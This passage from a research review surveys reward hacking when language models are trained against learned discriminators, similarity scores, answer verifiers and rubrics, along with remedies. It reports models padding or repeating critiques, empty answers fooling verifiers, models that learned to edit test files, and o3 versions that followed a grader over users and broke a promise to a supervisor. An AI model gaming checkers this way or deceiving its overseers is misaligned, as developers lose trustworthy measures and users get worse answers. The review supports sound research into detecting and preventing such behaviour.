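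### Keeping older outputs in the training data

A discriminator that trains only on the latest outputs can stop recognizing earlier ones. If the policy no longer produces a recurring flaw, examples of it disappear from the discriminator's training data, although the policy may still be able to produce it. Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. The policy still trained only on its new answers.

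The older comparisons also make the reward less extreme. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the current student does the opposite. The best discriminator then scores A 2.77 higher than B. If recent students gave each answer half the time and supply half of the batch, the gap falls to 2.01. The reward still favors A, but one unusual update affects it less.

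Ma and colleagues repeated the GPT-5-Chat experiment with two students. Their method scored higher than Ye and colleagues' version on all four test sets with all three AI judges, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. The judges graded the same answers, so their results are not independent.

Ma and colleagues also recorded how often the discriminator preferred the teacher's answer to a new answer from the student. In one pair of runs, each with 748 updates, it did so about 89% of the time with the original method and 90% with the older comparisons. The student's answers were therefore still easy to recognize, since perfect imitation would give 50%. Accuracy fell below 50% six times with the original method and once with the older comparisons. Successful reward hacking or an unlucky batch could cause such a dip, and they did not test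 for reward hacking directly.

The pool held 4,096 comparisons, which covered only 16 training steps. If a bad habit disappeared for longer than that, examples of it would again drop out of the discriminator's training data. A larger pool would keep examples for longer, but the discriminator would then be comparing the teacher with earlier versions of the student that no longer resembled the current one.

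### When the policy approaches the expert

*Escaping the Verifier* trains a critic to tell expert answers from the policy's. It keeps all past answers and draws half of the critic's training pairs from them. Without this store, the critic's own reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. The researchers concluded that the policy was cycling through a set of tricks, returning to old ones after the critic could no longer recognize them. Eventually the critic called every comparison a tie, and the policy stopped improving.

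In this experiment, retraining the critic on the latest outputs alone did not prevent exploitation. The smallest model tested improved its accuracy on mathematics problems from 29.6% before training to 35.4% without the store of past answers and 41.3% with the full method. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the store probably helped.

A second difficulty is that as the policy improves, a critic that scores one answer at a time has less evidence for telling the policy's answers from the expert's. If the imitation is perfect, the critic does no better than chance, and the optimizer reinforces whichever answers the critic happened to score as the expert's.

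The researchers addressed this with a relativistic critic, which sees the policy's answer beside an expert answer to the same question. It can choose either answer as the better one or declare a tie. On the mathematics problems, the rewards were:

| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

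A critic that guesses between the two answers earns 0.5 on average, so it scores higher by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. A group of ties gives the policy no training signal, just as a group of "inconclusive" verdicts from an examiner would give none, but this is better than training on random guesses. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons.

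A tie earns the policy partial credit. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which can make partial credit worth as much as full credit, so the researchers left out that step. Without it, if four answers out of 16 tie and the rest lose, each of the four gets an advantage of 0.45, compared with 0.75 if they win outright.

Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic saw only one answer at a time and 38.6% without the tie option. The difference between 38.6% and 41.3% could be due to chance. When the critic no longer had to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, it declared a tie every time.

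### Exploits that retraining can miss

Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they settle into a less visible form of reward hacking. They recommend anchoring the evaluator to outside preferences or making the competition more rigorous. The experiments on language models give some reason to take the warning seriously.

Ye and colleagues' discriminator began as a copy of the student, and in *Escaping the Verifier* a single model acts as both policy and critic. The discriminator may therefore have the same gaps in knowledge as the policy it judges. If neither can identify a confident statement as false, a false answer in the teacher's style may score as well as a true one. A more capable discriminator might detect the error, but Ye and colleagues got slightly worse results when they paired a student with a larger discriminator, which they attribute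 to an imbalance between the two models.

The timing of updates can also leave an exploit uncorrected. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator's reward to the main reward of a model that plays chords alongside a person. The added reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's score for an output. The discriminator trains only while the average of this reward over the last three updates is above 1. If all outputs got the same score, $D$ would have to be above 0.63. An exploit that kept the average reward below 1 would not trigger retraining.

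Retraining also depends on good reference examples. In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a learned reward may be unreliable when a robot strays far from the demonstrations, even though they train the reward alongside the policy. They therefore added a second signal that pulls the robot's actions toward expert-like ones. On a walking task, their method worked well with good demonstrations. When the demonstrations scored only 265, its policy scored 99, while two methods that copied the actions directly scored 247 and 218.

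Studies of this kind often report that reward hacking is absent or rare. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), which updates a reward model for image generation using reference images, says that the model can "largely avoid being hacked". How strong such a claim is depends on whether the researchers measured success in a way the policy was not trained to satisfy. The discriminator's score is not such a measure, because a successful exploit raises it.

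The mathematics problems in *Escaping the Verifier* provide such a measure, because the researchers could check the final answers. Training on the critic's reward raised the largest model's accuracy from 44.2% to 57.5%, compared with 66.2% when a verifier supplied the reward. Even this result came under conditions that favored the critic, since the expert answer it received alongside the policy's was the correct one.

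In poetry, which has no answer key, the rewards of the policy and the critic rose and fell during training. The validation scores also fluctuated, although they trended upward overall. The researchers say it is still unclear when such swings reflect several equally good styles of poem and when they reflect harmful instability.

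## Training against fixed similarity scores and answer verifiers

A fixed checker doesn't change during training, so a policy that finds an error in it can keep exploiting that error, as the student did with the frozen discriminator. Fixed checkers have also produced real improvements, but several that did well on tests before training were easy to exploit once a policy trained against them.

### Precision, recall and F1

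Word-overlap scores count the words that an output shares with a reference. If an output of $n$ words shares $m$ words with a reference of $r$ words, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+r}.$$

Precision is the share of the output that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the output covers. F1 is an average of the two that is high only when both are high. Suppose the reference answer is "flood damage closed the bridge":

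| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood closed the bridge | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A flood, fire, storm, crash or damage closed the bridge | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The second answer is worse, because it lists causes at random, but it gets perfect recall. F1 penalizes the padding in this case. In general, adding $k$ words of which $h$ match raises F1 whenever

$$\frac{h}{k} > \frac{m}{n+r},$$

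and the right-hand side is half the current F1. An answer with an F1 of 0.8 gains from padding only if more than 40% of the added words match. An answer with an F1 of 0.2 gains if more than 10% do, so F1 can still encourage a weak policy to guess.

### Models rewarded for critiques like human ones

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, applied these measures to points of criticism instead of words. They trained models to read two responses to a prompt, critique them and choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice is risky because a model can guess correctly half the time. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, 26% of its critiques were flawed, compared with 44% for one small model.

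They therefore looked for a way to score the critique itself, and tested several methods on 49 critiques they had labeled correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 36 correctly when it judged the critiques directly. When it compared them with critiques written by people, it got 46 right using recall, the highest score, and 42 using F1. Comparing only the main points gave 45 with either measure. The sample is too small to rank the best methods reliably.

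Recall then failed as a training reward. The models learned to produce far too many critiques, which raised their reward but lowered their benchmark performance. The test on 49 critiques did little to predict this, because those critiques did not come from a model that had learned to pad.

Wang and colleagues switched to scoring critiques by F1 on the main points. A model received a reward of 1 for the right choice, plus a bonus if its critique's F1 was above 0.5. In an extended run, which also used a second model to predict this reward, the answers became excessively long. The reward for critiques kept rising while the choices got worse. The models were repeating identical critiques.

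Repetition can raise F1 if the checker counts every copy as a match. Suppose a person made four points and the model makes four, two of which match. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, so the model gets no bonus. If it repeats one of the matching points, three of its five points match, precision rises to 0.6 and F1 to 0.55, and the model earns the bonus without saying anything new. Wang and colleagues told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. Like the length penalty in *AffectGPT-RL*, this instruction closes one particular loophole that someone had already noticed.

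The similarity reward still improved the models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus did better on all seven benchmarks than one trained the same way without it, averaging 63.4% against 61.6%. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but 63.4% is the mean of its seven scores.) The bonus applied only when the choice was right, and removing that condition lowered the average to 62.8%.

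Wang and colleagues also used the resulting models as checkers to train another model. On average, four AI judges preferred answers from the model trained with the similarity-based checker in 52% of comparisons, and answers from the model trained with the choice-only checker in 39%. The preferred model wrote shorter answers, so a bias toward longer answers is unlikely to explain the result.

### Gains from reference answers

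Similarity rewards have also helped models repair code. *SWE-RL* (2025) gave a model a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely the text of its bug fix matched a reference fix. A second model, trained for comparison, got 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The graded reward improved repair more. The second model almost never earned a reward, even at the end of training, so it had very little to learn from.

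Text similarity is less informative when two patches differ a lot. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that scores below 0.5 tended to guide training unreliably. One likely reason is that a bug can have several good fixes, so a patch that looks nothing like the reference may be wrong or may be another correct fix. Comparing the patches' meaning with a language model worked better and remained useful when the code looked different.

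Neither reward requires running the program, so training takes less compute, but a patch can score well and still not work. The developers can run tests afterwards to check whether higher similarity scores meant better repairs. Like *BLEUBERI*'s success with word overlap, these results are good evidence that a policy can learn something useful from being rewarded for resemblance, but a gain at the end of one run doesn't show that the reward would remain reliable under longer training.

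A reference answer can also serve as a standard to beat. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a model for emotionally supportive conversation, where there is no single correct answer. When they used a learned quality score directly as the reward, the policy began to exploit it after about 3,000 samples by writing ever longer replies. When they instead used the estimated probability that the reply was better than a good reference reply, the exploitation began after about 4,000 samples. Replacing the probability with a win or loss also delayed the exploitation.

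The reference therefore allowed about a third more training before the same failure. But the reward was not for resemblance, since a reply could differ completely from the reference and still beat it. The result supports using references as a point of comparison, but it is little evidence about rewarding similarity to them.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a checker's accuracy on a test poorly predicted how it would behave in training. The score that the policy exploited had picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs. A judge that reasoned in words before deciding got 93% on a stricter test, where it had to pick the better reply regardless of which came first. It gave a much more stable reward.

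Their judges of human-likeness showed the same problem more clearly. Zhang and colleagues first used leading language models as judges, and the policy learned to produce strange replies that those models took for human. They collected these replies as a test for two judges that they trained themselves:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary replies | Accuracy on replies that fooled earlier judges | Result in training |
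|---|---|---|---|
| Received only the reply | 91% | 91% | Severe reward hacking |
| Also received the conversation | 89% | 31% | Natural and coherent enough to use |

The first judge did better on both tests, but the policy trained against it learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation. The judge never received the conversation, so it couldn't penalize this. In this case, the judge's inputs mattered more than its measured accuracy.

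### Verifiers that accept empty answers

A verifier can be fooled even when its prompt includes the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but the verifier, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept marking them correct.

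They then gave ten empty answers to a range of verifiers, using questions from five collections. The last column shows the highest acceptance rate for any one empty answer on any one collection:

| Verifier | Average accepted | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
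| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, trained as a verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added to its training data | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. For training, the highest rate matters more than the average because the optimizer can make the most successful empty answer more common. Gupta and Joshi would call such an error systematic rather than random.

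Ordinary tests would not have revealed the weakness. Zhao and colleagues compared the verifiers' judgments with human ones on 500 normal answers, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The large Qwen model scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.90, although one accepted empty answers more than four times as often as the other.

Handwriting examiners are supposed to reject questioned writing that is too short or simple before they compare it. The verifiers had no such step, but Zhao and colleagues in effect trained one into a 7-billion-parameter model by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labeled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new verifier matched human judgments as well as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply become more reluctant to accept answers.

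### Rubrics and a stricter panel

Many questions have no single correct answer to compare with. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, and have a verifier decide which ones the answer meets. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the verifier credits it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

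This is a weighted form of recall. The policy gets more reward by covering more of the list, and extra material doesn't lower the reward unless a criterion forbids it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with this kind of reward. They ran each experiment once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training.

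Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Run | Verifier's agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training, out of all judgments | New credits rejected by the whole panel during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
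| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns have different denominators, so the jump from 10.3% to 39% does not by itself show exploitation. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence because both figures use the same measure. By the end of the medical run, most of the answers that the weak verifier newly rewarded were ones no panel member accepted. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

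The panel's verdicts also come from models, but results on an outside benchmark support them. On HealthBench, which scores medical answers against rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, even though its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

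Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the verifier credited it when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Training increased the number of errors but did not much change the mix of types.

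A better verifier could not correct a flaw in the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

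The cause is probably the same as for padding under recall. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that required checking for errors or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell slightly. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not retrain the policy with different rubric weights to see whether the problem went away.

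### Whether policies aim at the checker

A policy could find each of these exploits by trial and error and learn to repeat it. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the checker rewards and doing that, even if users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. The suspect who added signs of handwriting to a stamped signature did something similar, trying to pass the examiner's test as well as reproduce the signature.

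Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains how reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may hack by habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about how a grader will score it. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. Its outputs would then look the same as those of a model that wants to do what its developers intended.

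To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is unreliable because the model may recognize a test, so they trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy tends to use the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

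They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their preferences among those three changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

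A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the opposite. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
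|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. The late version would therefore have looked like an improvement on a test that it believed rewarded honesty.

This is strong evidence about these versions of o3, but it comes from a single training run, and the increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Training on invented documents may have had side effects, although these would not easily explain why the later versions responded more to the grader in particular. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of different rewards, so it can't show whether similarity scores or answer verifiers cause reward-seeking.

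Two other models are more closely linked to verifiers, because Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained them on programming problems with a reward for passing tests, and both had learned to change the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version. The average gap in favor of the grader's preferred style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so learning that one exploit seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general, though to very different degrees.

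### Remedies compared

Stricter verifiers produce the best results in training. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B stopped the growth in wrongly credited criteria and cut the loss of overall quality in the medical run by roughly half or more. In the science run, the loss fell from 1.65 points to 0.31. The stronger verifier did not eliminate either problem, and it cost substantially more to run.

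Training a verifier on known exploits takes fewer resources and nearly eliminated the errors that Zhao and colleagues tested. But they measured its error rate on ten empty answers chosen in advance. The handwriting checker did well against untrained forgers but badly against trained ones, so the verifier's error rate may not stay low against a policy that can look for new exploits.

Changing the verifier's prompt can also help. When Zhao and colleagues gave the verifier only the answer and the reference, without the question, the large Qwen model's average acceptance of empty answers fell from 66.8% to 11.6%. But it still accepted 50% on one collection of general reasoning questions, and a verifier often needs to see such questions to judge the answers.

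Taking repeated verdicts from the same judge is not a reliable way to prevent errors. Zhao and colleagues had verifiers write out their reasoning and took the majority of five verdicts. The large Qwen model accepted fewer empty answers, 50.9% on average, but the small one's acceptance rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. They introduced the written reasoning and the voting together, so it is unclear how much of this was due to voting. Voting can reduce random errors, but if a judge makes the same mistake most of the time, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

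Using several judges should work better if they make different mistakes. Two independent judges that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of bad answers would both accept only 0.5%. Handwriting examiners come fairly close to this independence, since a second examiner would catch most false positives. Language models may not, since the weak and strong rubric verifiers failed in similar ways. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only to evaluate the policy, so its success in detecting exploitation doesn't show how well it would have worked as the reward.

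Changing the optimizer is another option. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploits often lie at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot. Its method penalizes steep gradients, which steers training toward flatter regions. In one experiment, a small model learned to fool a judge that had the correct answers, and the model's true performance collapsed, but this did not happen with the penalty. The theory does not cover errors in flat regions of the reward. For example, a judge that accepted almost any long answer might have no sharp peak to avoid.

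Held-out checks, which aren't part of the reward, can show when to stop training, though they don't prevent exploitation. Using HealthBench this way would have ended the weak-verifier run at step 200, while the training reward gave no reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

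Both signals depend on rubrics, so they can miss what the rubrics leave out. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer should contain. Its scores kept rising in the strong-verifier run even though the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the original model's answers. A held-out check needs to measure quality differently from the reward, or it will repeat the reward's mistakes. Such a check is also weaker against a reward-seeking policy, which may detect it and produce answers that score well on it.
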